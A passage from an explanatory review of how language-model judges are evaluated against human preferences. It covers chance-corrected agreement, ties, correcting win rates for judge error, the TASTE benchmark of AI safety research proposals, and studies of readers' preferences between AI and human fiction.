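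Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement, which leaves out ties, is 84.9%. If kappa also left out ties, and the two positions won about equally often, it would be 0.70, or 15 points lower. The reported kappa is 0.51, another 19 points lower. More than half of the drop therefore probably comes from including ties, which makes the set of pairs harder to judge, and the rest from correcting for chance.

When there are two possible verdicts and the labels are balanced, the correction alone lowers the figure by the judge's error rate. This is mostly why the average fall was only 10 points on RewardBench, where the judges made few errors and there were no ties.

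A kappa of about 0.5 shows that "85% agreement" is a poor description of how a judge handles the whole of MT-Bench, but it does not show that the judge is much worse than a person. Like a percentage, a kappa is easy to misread without a human baseline. In the 2023 data, two people agreed on 63% of first answers and 67% of follow-ups with ties counted. If guessing would give 33% agreement, those figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.5. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51, so the best of them matched the human labels about as well as another person would have. The comparison is rough because chance agreement depends on how often each side calls a tie.

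### Ties and close pairs

People disagree more often about whether two answers are equal than about which is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the analysis left out one person whose verdicts matched the others' less well. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer, and the other 37% were between opposite preferences.

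Casu and colleagues scored each judge model against all 600 individual verdicts, five per pair, instead of a majority label for each pair. They call this set of verdicts a soft reference. If four people choose A and one chooses B, a judge that picks A gets four matches and one miss. Their version of kappa gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other doesn't. The six judge models scored between 0.21 and 0.32. Each person, scored the same way against the other four, got between 0.30 and 0.41, so the best model was near the bottom of the human range.

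The rating method partly explains the judges' ties. Each model rated the answers separately from 1 to 10, and equal ratings counted as a tie. A model that gives both answers an 8 might still pick one if it had to choose. Five of the six models tied more often than people did, and one tied on 42% of pairs, compared with 23% for people. When a model and a person both chose a winner, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time. This is well below the 85% on MT-Bench, perhaps because six fairly recent models wrote these answers, so fewer were obviously bad.

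Some applications need a judge that can report ties. A company checking whether a cheaper chatbot is as good as its current one hopes to find no difference, so a judge that always picks a winner is useless for this purpose. For ranking chatbots, though, a tie has much the same effect as a vote that could have gone either way, so confusing the two does little harm.

Even with ties removed, GPT-4's agreement with people in the 2023 study rose from about 70% for pairs of chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. The 85% average depends on which chatbots the researchers chose. It includes comparisons between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, where almost any judge could pick the better chatbot. Someone choosing between two of today's leading chatbots is comparing a pair more like those with about 70% agreement.

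In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) handle close pairs by measuring the gap between answers. They ask language models to write as someone from a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 might have, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. For the hardest questions, they have genuine passages from the period and several flawed alternatives. A judge model must choose one passage from every pair, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a scale for each question. New answers are placed on the scale by comparing them with these passages.

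To check the scale, Underwood and colleagues also asked six people to rank pairs of answers, and they analyse agreement by how far apart the answers are on the scale, which is more informative than a single percentage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.2 should win only 55% of comparisons, so a person's disagreement with the judge on such a pair is not evidence against the judge. An answer that leads by 2 should win 88%, so frequent disagreement there would mean that the scale was wrong or that the judge and the people used different criteria.

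### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

A judge model may compare a new chatbot with an old one on thousands of questions and pick the new one half the time, even if the two aren't equally good. The judge can miss some of the new chatbot's wins and count some of its losses as wins, so the 50% it reports can be quite different from the true win rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two facts about the judge. Write q₁ for the share of true wins it recognises as wins, q₀ for the share of true losses it recognises as losses, and p for the win rate it reports. The estimated true win rate is

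θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

If the judge correctly labels 90% of true wins and 70% of true losses, an observed win rate of 50% implies a true win rate of (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. For example, if the new chatbot truly wins on 100 of 300 questions and loses on 200, the judge labels 90 of the wins correctly and 60 of the losses as wins. That makes 150 recorded wins out of 300, or 50%.

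This judge estimates a true win rate of 75% correctly, because its missed wins and false wins cancel out. It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones, so a true 90% comes out as 84%. A modest improvement from one version of a chatbot to the next will therefore look smaller than it is.

The formula has several conditions:

- Each comparison has two possible results. If ties are allowed, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true result replaces the two rates.
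- The two rates add up to more than 1. A judge that guesses has rates that add up to exactly 1, and the formula then divides by zero.
- People have labelled a separate set of pairs, from which the researcher can estimate the rates.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled pairs as on the pairs being tested. The share of wins may differ between the two sets.
- Each pair has one true result. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements.

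The requirement for equal error rates is the hardest to meet, because judges err more on close pairs. A developer who estimates the rates on comparisons between strong and weak chatbots, then applies them to two strong ones, will get the wrong correction. When errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the comparisons by it, correcting each group separately, and averaging the results.

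The corrected estimate is also imprecise. Suppose people label 100 true wins and 100 true losses, and the judge classifies 90 of the wins and 70 of the losses correctly. Even with unlimited test questions, the 95% interval around the corrected 33% runs from roughly 23% to 44%. If the same people had instead voted on 200 randomly chosen test questions, with no judge model, the interval would have been about 27% to 40%. On Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues found that none of the judges they tested was yet accurate enough for the corrected method to beat human votes alone with the same number of human labels. The correction makes more sense when a developer can reuse one set of labels for many later tests, provided that the judge's error rates don't change between them.

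### Do preferences put models in the same order as accuracy?

A judge that is wrong about many single pairs may still rank chatbots well, because errors that favour no particular chatbot tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this with five benchmarks whose questions have known answers. They removed the multiple-choice options so that models had to write their answers in full, and ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark by accuracy. A small judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's choices to produce a second ranking, which they compared with the first.

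On four of the benchmarks, the rankings disagreed about the order of 6% to 9% of pairs of models. For the 12 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, this was 4 of 66 pairs. The researchers had first removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another model's. This made the task easier, but they report that the effect was limited.

The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, tests factual knowledge, and the judge could answer just 4.9% of the questions. The judge's comparisons still put 80% of pairs of models in the right order. When Remeli and Hardt asked it whether each answer was correct, one at a time, the resulting ranking put only 62% of pairs in the right order. Comparing also worked better for two of the other three weak judges they tried. A strong judge did about equally well with either method, so comparison is most useful when the judge's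 ability is unknown.

The rankings were accurate even though nearly 60% of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and another 50%, independently of each other. On half of the questions, both are right or both are wrong, and the judge picks at random. On the rest, it picks the right answer 70% of the time. The better model then wins 52% of all comparisons. The judge is too unreliable to trust on any one question, but over 5,000 comparisons the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to show which model is better.

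A consistent bias does not cancel in this way. In the same example, the better model's lead disappears if style leads the judge to choose the weaker model 54% of the time when neither answer is more correct. Remeli and Hardt looked for such biases by adjusting for length, formatting and whether the answer came from the judge's own model family, and the rankings barely changed.

They did find one feature that strongly affected the judge's choices. Some models failed to stop after their final answer and repeated parts of it. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, adding repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong. When only one answer was right, repetition had little or no effect. Since the models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate, marking them down helped the ranking. But this would no longer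 help if developers fixed the repetition without making their models more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test what happens when a developer trains a model to win comparisons.

Their result also applies to a narrower kind of preference than a Chatbot Arena vote. They asked the judge which answer it was more confident was correct, using the same questions they used to measure accuracy. People who vote on a travel blog post or a piece of advice are looking for things other than correctness, and those tasks have no accuracy ranking to compare with the votes.

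Preference and accuracy can rank models in opposite orders when they are measured on different questions. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 good conversations. Its average score from GPT-4 on MT-Bench rose from 2.7 to 6.0 out of 10, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35% to 37%. The larger Alpaca-13B scored much lower on MT-Bench, at 4.5, but higher on MMLU, at 48%.

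## A test against researchers' preferences between proposals

Experts choosing between research proposals agree much less often than people voting on chatbot answers. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, studied scientists who separately ranked requests for time on ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile. Two reviewers put the same pair of requests in the same order only 56% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared research ideas written by language models and agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time.

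Verdicts like these make a poor test of a judge model. If two experts agree 53% of the time, a model that gives one answer per pair can match at most 62% of verdicts, so an excellent judge would score little better than a useless one. A better test needs pairs on which experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to find such pairs among proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems.

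### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

A language model wrote the proposals in this test. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to write prompts, each describing a problem that research might help to solve. After discarding weak prompts and adding some of their own, the team had 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each prompt, and model graders, with some human review, narrowed each set of 80 to three. That left 135 proposals of about 250 words each.

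Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each prompt. Working alone at first, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each prompt then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each revised their own scores without having to agree with their partner.

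The two pairs did not talk to each other, so one pair's scores can check the other's. This matters because discussion hardly brought the two NeurIPS committees closer together. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) cites similar results from other kinds of review. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement of 0.67 within mock grant panels and −0.05 between them, where 0 is chance. ALMA's reviewers also agreed more after discussion, on 63% to 71% of pairs, but those figures compare members of the same panel.

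### What discussion and confidence contributed

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. The table covers proposals written for the same prompt and leaves out ties.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
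| Any | 53% | 49% |

The study's main result here is that agreement rose from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence preferences after it. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49%, and both figures are consistent with chance. Counting only strong-confidence preferences, without discussion, raised agreement to 59%.

Discussion may still improve the judgements people feel sure about. If it only cancelled out random errors, averaging two partners' original scores should work about as well. When Baig and colleagues averaged those scores for the preferences that were strong before discussion, agreement was 57%.

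But the evidence for this is weak. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points, and it exceeds 59% by only about one standard error. One researcher made 30 of the 58 comparisons and agreed with the other pair on 62% of them, barely above the 59% for all their preferences before discussion. The other six researchers who reported strong confidence reached about 75%, but on only 28 comparisons in total.

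Requiring a larger gap between scores raised agreement more. When Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points, agreement rose from 68% to 83% for proposals from the same prompt, and from 64% to 79% for proposals from different prompts. Comparing across prompts is possible because every proposal has a score on the same scale, and it produces many more pairs.

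Requiring strong confidence and a two-point gap left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, with 74 of the pairs drawn from different prompts.

The label on each pair is one researcher's preference. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including 38 from one person, and four supplied none. TASTE therefore mostly measures agreement with three people, although the others helped to check their labels.

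### Estimating a researcher's score

Interpreting a model's score on TASTE requires a human baseline, but when two proposals come from different prompts, there is often no second researcher who scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took each proposal's score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label, chosen at random, and treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. Seven of the 92 proposal pairs produced only ties. On the other 85, the constructed preference matched the label 77% of the time.

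The more usual method uses only pairs in which another researcher scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues report that it gives 83% rather than 77%, but it covers just 50 pairs. The results differ partly because some people give higher marks than others. Suppose two researchers both think proposal A is better than proposal B, but the strict one scores them 3 and 2 and the generous one 5 and 4. Comparing the strict researcher's score for A with the generous researcher's score for B puts B ahead by 4 to 3, although both prefer A. Baig and colleagues therefore think 77% is slightly too low. The two methods also cover different pairs, and with so few pairs, the six-point difference could be due to chance.

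The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When Baig and colleagues chose most of the removed pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%.

### How much 60% on 92 pairs can show

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model saw the instructions given to the researchers and estimated the probability that the person who supplied the label had preferred each proposal. Baig and colleagues averaged these estimates over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the prompts, to get one verdict per pair. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. The lowest score was 41%.

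If the 92 pairs were independent, the standard error of Fable 5's score would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from 50% to 70%, so the score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The pairs are not independent, because they share proposals. A model that underrates one excellent proposal may get every pair containing it wrong. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) treats data of this kind as overlapping clusters, one for each shared member. For ordinary clusters, survey statisticians use Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for evaluations of language models:

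design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The design effect multiplies the variance that independent results would have. For overlapping pairs, it is reasonable to replace n̄ − 1 with the average number of other pairs that share a proposal with a given pair. In TASTE, four proposals appear ten times each, and the other 46 fill the remaining 144 places in the pairs. Even if those 46 appear about equally often, the average pair shares a proposal with 7.3 others, so the design effect is at least 1 + 7.3ρ. The true value of ρ is unknown, but even a small value would increase the variance noticeably.

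| Correlation between pairs that share a proposal | Equivalent number of independent pairs | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 50% to 70% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 47% to 73% |
| 0.2 | 37 | 44% to 76% |

These intervals are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The scores of the 19 models are also close to what guessing would produce. Their average is 52%, and their standard deviation is 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 for independent guesses on 92 pairs. The best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. The scores therefore give little support to any ranking of the models, though they don't prove that the models were guessing, since models that make similar mistakes would have scores closer together. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference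 and 62% when asked for its own.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort, where the model thinks little before answering, to 60% at maximum effort. When it scored proposals one at a time, accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. But both tests use the same pairs, and a rise of 12 points is a net gain of only 11 pairs. If about 30 answers changed between right and wrong, that gain would be two standard errors. If more changed, it would be smaller in standard errors. Fable 5 was also the only model to improve in both tests.

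People scored 17 points higher than Fable 5, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors if the pairs were independent. Much of the gap comes from the four most repeated proposals. On the 52 pairs without them, Baig and colleagues found that people scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a difference smaller than its standard error. The overall figures imply that on the other 40 pairs, people scored above 85% and Fable 5 about 58%. Fable 5 may have missed something in those four proposals that researchers saw clearly, but four proposals are too few to show that it generally judges worse.

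### What researchers disagreed about and what models missed

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used Fable 5 to summarise and classify 129 disagreements by main cause. The percentages depend on a model's reading of the transcripts, so they are only a rough guide.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
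| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Discussion can often settle misreadings, missing knowledge and confusing text, which make up about a third of the total. Another 44% comes from different expectations and different weights, which can remain after discussion. This may be why discussion helped only where researchers ended up confident, if it helped at all.

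The models often went wrong by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt. The instructions said that every proposal answered its prompt well enough and that judges should focus on the research itself. Yet when both proposals came from the same prompt, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised five leading models' average accuracy by 17 points on same-prompt pairs and did not change it on other pairs.

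Fable 5 shows the pattern clearly. With the prompts visible, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts but only 31% on the 18 from the same prompt, while researchers scored 76% and 82%. The 69% suggests that Fable 5 comes close to people when the two proposals share no prompt for it to concentrate on, but it scored lower, at 61%, on the same 74 pairs with the prompts hidden. The 31% represents five or six correct answers out of 18, so its exact value means little.

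The models may also have recognised a quality that researchers valued but given it little weight in their own preferences. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to carry out. The models' answers about novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. Their answers about importance correlated with their own preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' preferences at no more than 0.23.

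### Objections to the comparison

Baig and colleagues concluded that models perform worse than human researchers on TASTE. In an online discussion, one reader objected that the researchers had talked and revised their scores while the models had not, and that the researchers agreed better than chance only after doing so. One of the study's authors accepted both points and said that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The author still thought that giving a model more reasoning effort was more principled than making it imitate a conversation, because a capable model should use the extra thinking more efficiently on its own.

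That reply works for misreadings, which a model can catch by reading again, but less well for missing knowledge. A discussion partner may have read a paper that the first researcher has not, but a model that thinks for longer without looking anything up gains no new information, and a copy of it would have little to add. The reader asked whether a debate between several models would close the gap, which the study did not test. Discussion without the confidence filter failed to raise agreement among people, so there is no strong reason to expect debate alone to do so for models.

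Another reader argued that neither side had enough time or information for a considered opinion. The reader estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. The study's schedule supports the ten-minute estimate, since it gave researchers 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. Ten minutes is enough to read 250 words but not to check whether someone has already done the work. TASTE therefore compares people's quick judgements with models' quick judgements. This resembles a first round of selection, but it is weak evidence of how people or models would choose after a day of reading the literature. It also does not show which proposals would have led to better research, because that would require carrying them out.

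One reader objected to building the benchmark at all, seeing it as a test of general research taste that Anthropic could train its models to pass. The author replied that nobody knows how far progress on one benchmark of this kind carries over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger already if it carried over easily. The author also expected safety researchers to use the method for collecting labels more than capabilities researchers would, but granted that the risk would grow if such skills came to carry over better. The method seems more useful than the 92 pairs, but it would work equally well for collecting preferences in other kinds of research.

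### What choosing clear pairs does

TASTE covers a small and unusual part of the choices researchers made. After discussion, Baig and colleagues had about 8,500 comparisons between proposals from different prompts in which neither side gave a tie. TASTE includes only the 135 comparisons, fewer than 2%, that had strong confidence and a two-point gap. When the first researcher had only weak or medium confidence, the other researchers agreed about 50% of the time.

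The gap between 77% for people and 60% for a model applies to pairs on which someone saw a large difference and felt sure of it. These are the right pairs for testing whether models miss what experts find obvious. On a typical pair, though, one researcher predicts another's preference hardly better than a coin flip, so a model that did little better than chance would match the human baseline. The gap therefore doesn't mean that replacing a researcher with the model would make 17% of choices worse.

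Doubtful labels do not explain most of Fable 5's errors on the 92 pairs. On 63 of them, the other researchers' scores mostly supported the label. Fable 5 chose the labelled proposal on 64% of those 63, only slightly more than its 60% overall.

The selection could still inflate people's score. Baig and colleagues used the same ratings to check their filters and to estimate the 77%, so some of the rise in agreement may be due to chance and not recur with new proposals. They also collected ratings on 24 further prompts, using a slightly different way of generating proposals and only four of the ten researchers. Agreement on these was much lower, which they took as a sign of poor quality, so they left the ratings out. They may be right, but keeping only the data on which people agree will tend to give people a high score.

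The way the proposals were selected may have lowered the models' scores. Model graders had already chosen the 135 proposals from 3,600, so those proposals probably resemble one another in the qualities that models recognise, which makes them harder for models to rank. Selecting pairs by researchers' confidence then kept those in which people still saw a large difference. Together, the two steps favour pairs that people can tell apart but models cannot. Repeating the test on proposals drawn at random from the original 3,600 would show how much of the gap this selection explains.

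## Tests against readers' preferences in fiction and other prose

Readers of fiction want different things, so a judge model that agrees with people who teach creative writing may disagree with most people who buy novels. Agreement with readers therefore means little unless the kind of reader is specified.

### Trained and general readers of the same passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same pairs of passages to both kinds of reader. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should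 happen.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then served as judges, but no writer judged their own work. Three writers and about 20 general readers compared each human passage with an AI one, without labels showing which was which. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

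| Share choosing the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, AI given instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, AI fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI given instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, trained readers preferred the human passages on writing quality and general readers preferred the AI ones. Afterwards both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers more strongly. The paper mostly gives odds ratios, and the instructions-only shares above are calculated from them. Trained readers chose the human passage 73% of the time, less than three times as often as the AI one. The paper describes the corresponding odds ratio of 0.13 as an eightfold preference for human writing, but that ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the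 odds of choosing the human one, which squares the preference.

A judge that always picked the AI passage would match 27% of trained readers' verdicts in the first round and 70% of general readers' verdicts in the second. An agreement figure for literary prose is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the readers were and how the texts were produced.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained readers disliked. An AI detector flagged 97% of the first-round AI passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, trained readers were less likely to choose passages that the detector scored as more machine-like, but general readers were not. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on trained readers.

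The trained readers' change in preference is less certain than the general readers'. The second round had only 30 AI passages, each paired with three human ones, and the 95% interval around 58% is about 52% to 63%. The interval accounts for repeated judgements by the same reader but not for reuse of the same passage, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time, but preferred AI writing 62% of the time once the AI was fine-tuned. The study used the same 28 writers and apparently the same passages, so it is not an independent confirmation. The 82.7% is higher than 73% because it counts majority votes of three experts, which magnify any preference the individual experts tend to share.

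The second study also gives the readers' reasons. Its 131 lay judges mostly praised writing that was clear, flowing and easy to follow. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and what particular images or sentences contributed to the passage. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said that learning they had chosen AI passages made them doubt their own taste.

### What to match when readers hardly agree

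In the first round, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI passage, these kappas mean that two trained readers agreed on about 77% of pairs and two general readers on about 55%. After fine-tuning, the kappas were 0.67 and 0.12.

A model that gives one answer per pair could therefore match at most 87% of the trained readers' first-round verdicts and at most 66% of the general readers'. A score of 62% would be poor for the first group but close to the maximum for the second.

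General readers' agreement is low, but their lean towards the AI passages is clear across about 2,850 first-round verdicts on quality. Many readers are needed to find out what the group thinks of one particular pair. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two readers, the average of about 24 general readers is as reliable as the average of three trained ones. It therefore makes sense to test whether a model can predict which passage trained readers would choose, but for general readers a better target is the share who prefer each passage. When they are split 55–45, a model that predicts the split describes them better than one that confidently names a winner.

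Without repeat judgements, we can't tell from a kappa of 0.08 whether a model would do better by learning individual tastes. Evidence from chatbot voters is mixed. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and others that fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of models for each of 115 voters. On average, these rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes, but the figure was 0.43 when the researchers used Elo, a rating system from chess. Such a large change suggests that much of the apparent difference between voters' tastes came from the ranking method.

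Trained readers agree with each other more than untrained readers do, but this doesn't necessarily make them a better standard. They may agree because they learned the same preferences on similar programmes, and a company that sells bedtime stories has little reason to care about those preferences. Sometimes, however, the less expert group is a worse source. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by experts, paid crowd workers and two judge models. The crowd workers' most common rating was 4 on every criterion, whatever the experts thought. On three of the four criteria, both models agreed with the experts much better than the crowd workers did. Training a model to match the crowd workers' ratings would probably have made it a worse judge of summaries.

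### Why studies of AI fiction reach opposite results

Some studies find that readers prefer AI stories, while others find that they overwhelmingly prefer human ones. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that differences between readers explain much of this disagreement. They reanalysed five datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two texts the reader had rated higher, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length, readability and variation in mood. They then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their ratings.

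The method divided the readers into two groups without using any information about their backgrounds. Sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability best predicted the ratings of one group, who were mostly lay readers. Variety of themes, rhythm and changes of mood mattered more for the other group, who were mostly critics and professional writers. Both groups included literature students.

Business students preferred AI texts in 57.6% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and expert readers in 13% in one dataset and 2% in another. Differences between the readers can't fully explain this drop, because the texts also differed between datasets. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of ordinary writers, while the experts who chose AI 2% of the time compared AI texts with stories from *The New Yorker*. The feature analysis has a similar weakness, because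 a feature can predict ratings only if it varies among the texts a reader saw.

The studies by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both groups the same pairs. The groups still differed by 30 percentage points before fine-tuning. This supports the main claim of Marco and colleagues, though the difference is smaller than the 55-point range across their datasets.

### Removing the mistakes

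A judge model can often pick the better of two texts by spotting an error in the other. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025, which is meant to prevent this by pairing texts that differ only in subjective quality.

Twenty AI models each wrote five responses to prompts in 51 categories, from eulogies and advertisements to fantasy. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and fit to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the two scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were similar. This left 1,200 English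 pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

The filtering was incomplete. The preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, with standard deviations of 1,802 and 593. The paired texts therefore cannot all be close in length, and length may still help or mislead a judge. Under the scoring guide, texts in the wrong language or with a rigid template scored 1, which was also the median score of the rejected Chinese texts, so some Chinese pairs probably differ in basic competence as well as in taste.

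On these pairs, 14 judge models chose the labelled text 53.9% of the time on average, and seven reward models chose it 58.2% of the time. Individual models differed by more than sampling error would explain. On the English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro chose it 68.7% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48.1%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points for 1,200 pairs.

Whether 60% is a bad score depends on the human baseline. If the pairs typically split opinion 70 to 30, that baseline would be only 61%. It is probably higher, because the one-point gap should make opinion less divided than that.

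*Beyond Correctness* also reports "catastrophic" instability between genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where they imply that there were only 11 pairs, with two correct answers for the lowest score and nine for the highest.

### Does it help to reason before scoring?

Over both languages, the three reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring average 64.6%, against 52.7% for the four that output a score directly. The benchmark's most striking claim instead compares that 52.7% with 81.8%, which is one reasoning model's result on the English pairs.

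| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |

Most of the reasoning models' advantage comes from the one in the first row. The other two average 58%, about the same as RM-Mistral-7B, which does not reason. The direct scorers are also a weak comparison group. One of them, AceMath-7B, was built to judge mathematics. Its English results are also identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

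Later tests give little support to the claim. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), another reasoning reward model, RRM-7B, scored only 44.7% on WritingPreferenceBench. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models across diverse preferences, reports 67.7% on writing for a direct scorer and 62.4% for a model that generates its verdict as text. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses LitBench, a set of story pairs labelled by votes on Reddit, and reports 69.8% for the direct scorer UltraRM-13B and 65.1% for the reasoning model RM-R1-14B. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparisons don't show that reasoning is harmful, but they make it unlikely that reasoning was what most models lacked.

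### Where performance stands in 2026

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (June 2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues tested newer judge models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The last column below can be calculated from the other two if the judges called no ties.

| Judge | Matches the label | Verdict changes with order | Matches when the verdict holds |
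|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

With 263 pairs, the standard error is about three percentage points, so most small differences in the table are not reliable. Qwen judged six more pairs correctly with thinking mode on. GPT-5.2 was not clearly better than guessing, although it is generally a much stronger model than Qwen3-32B.

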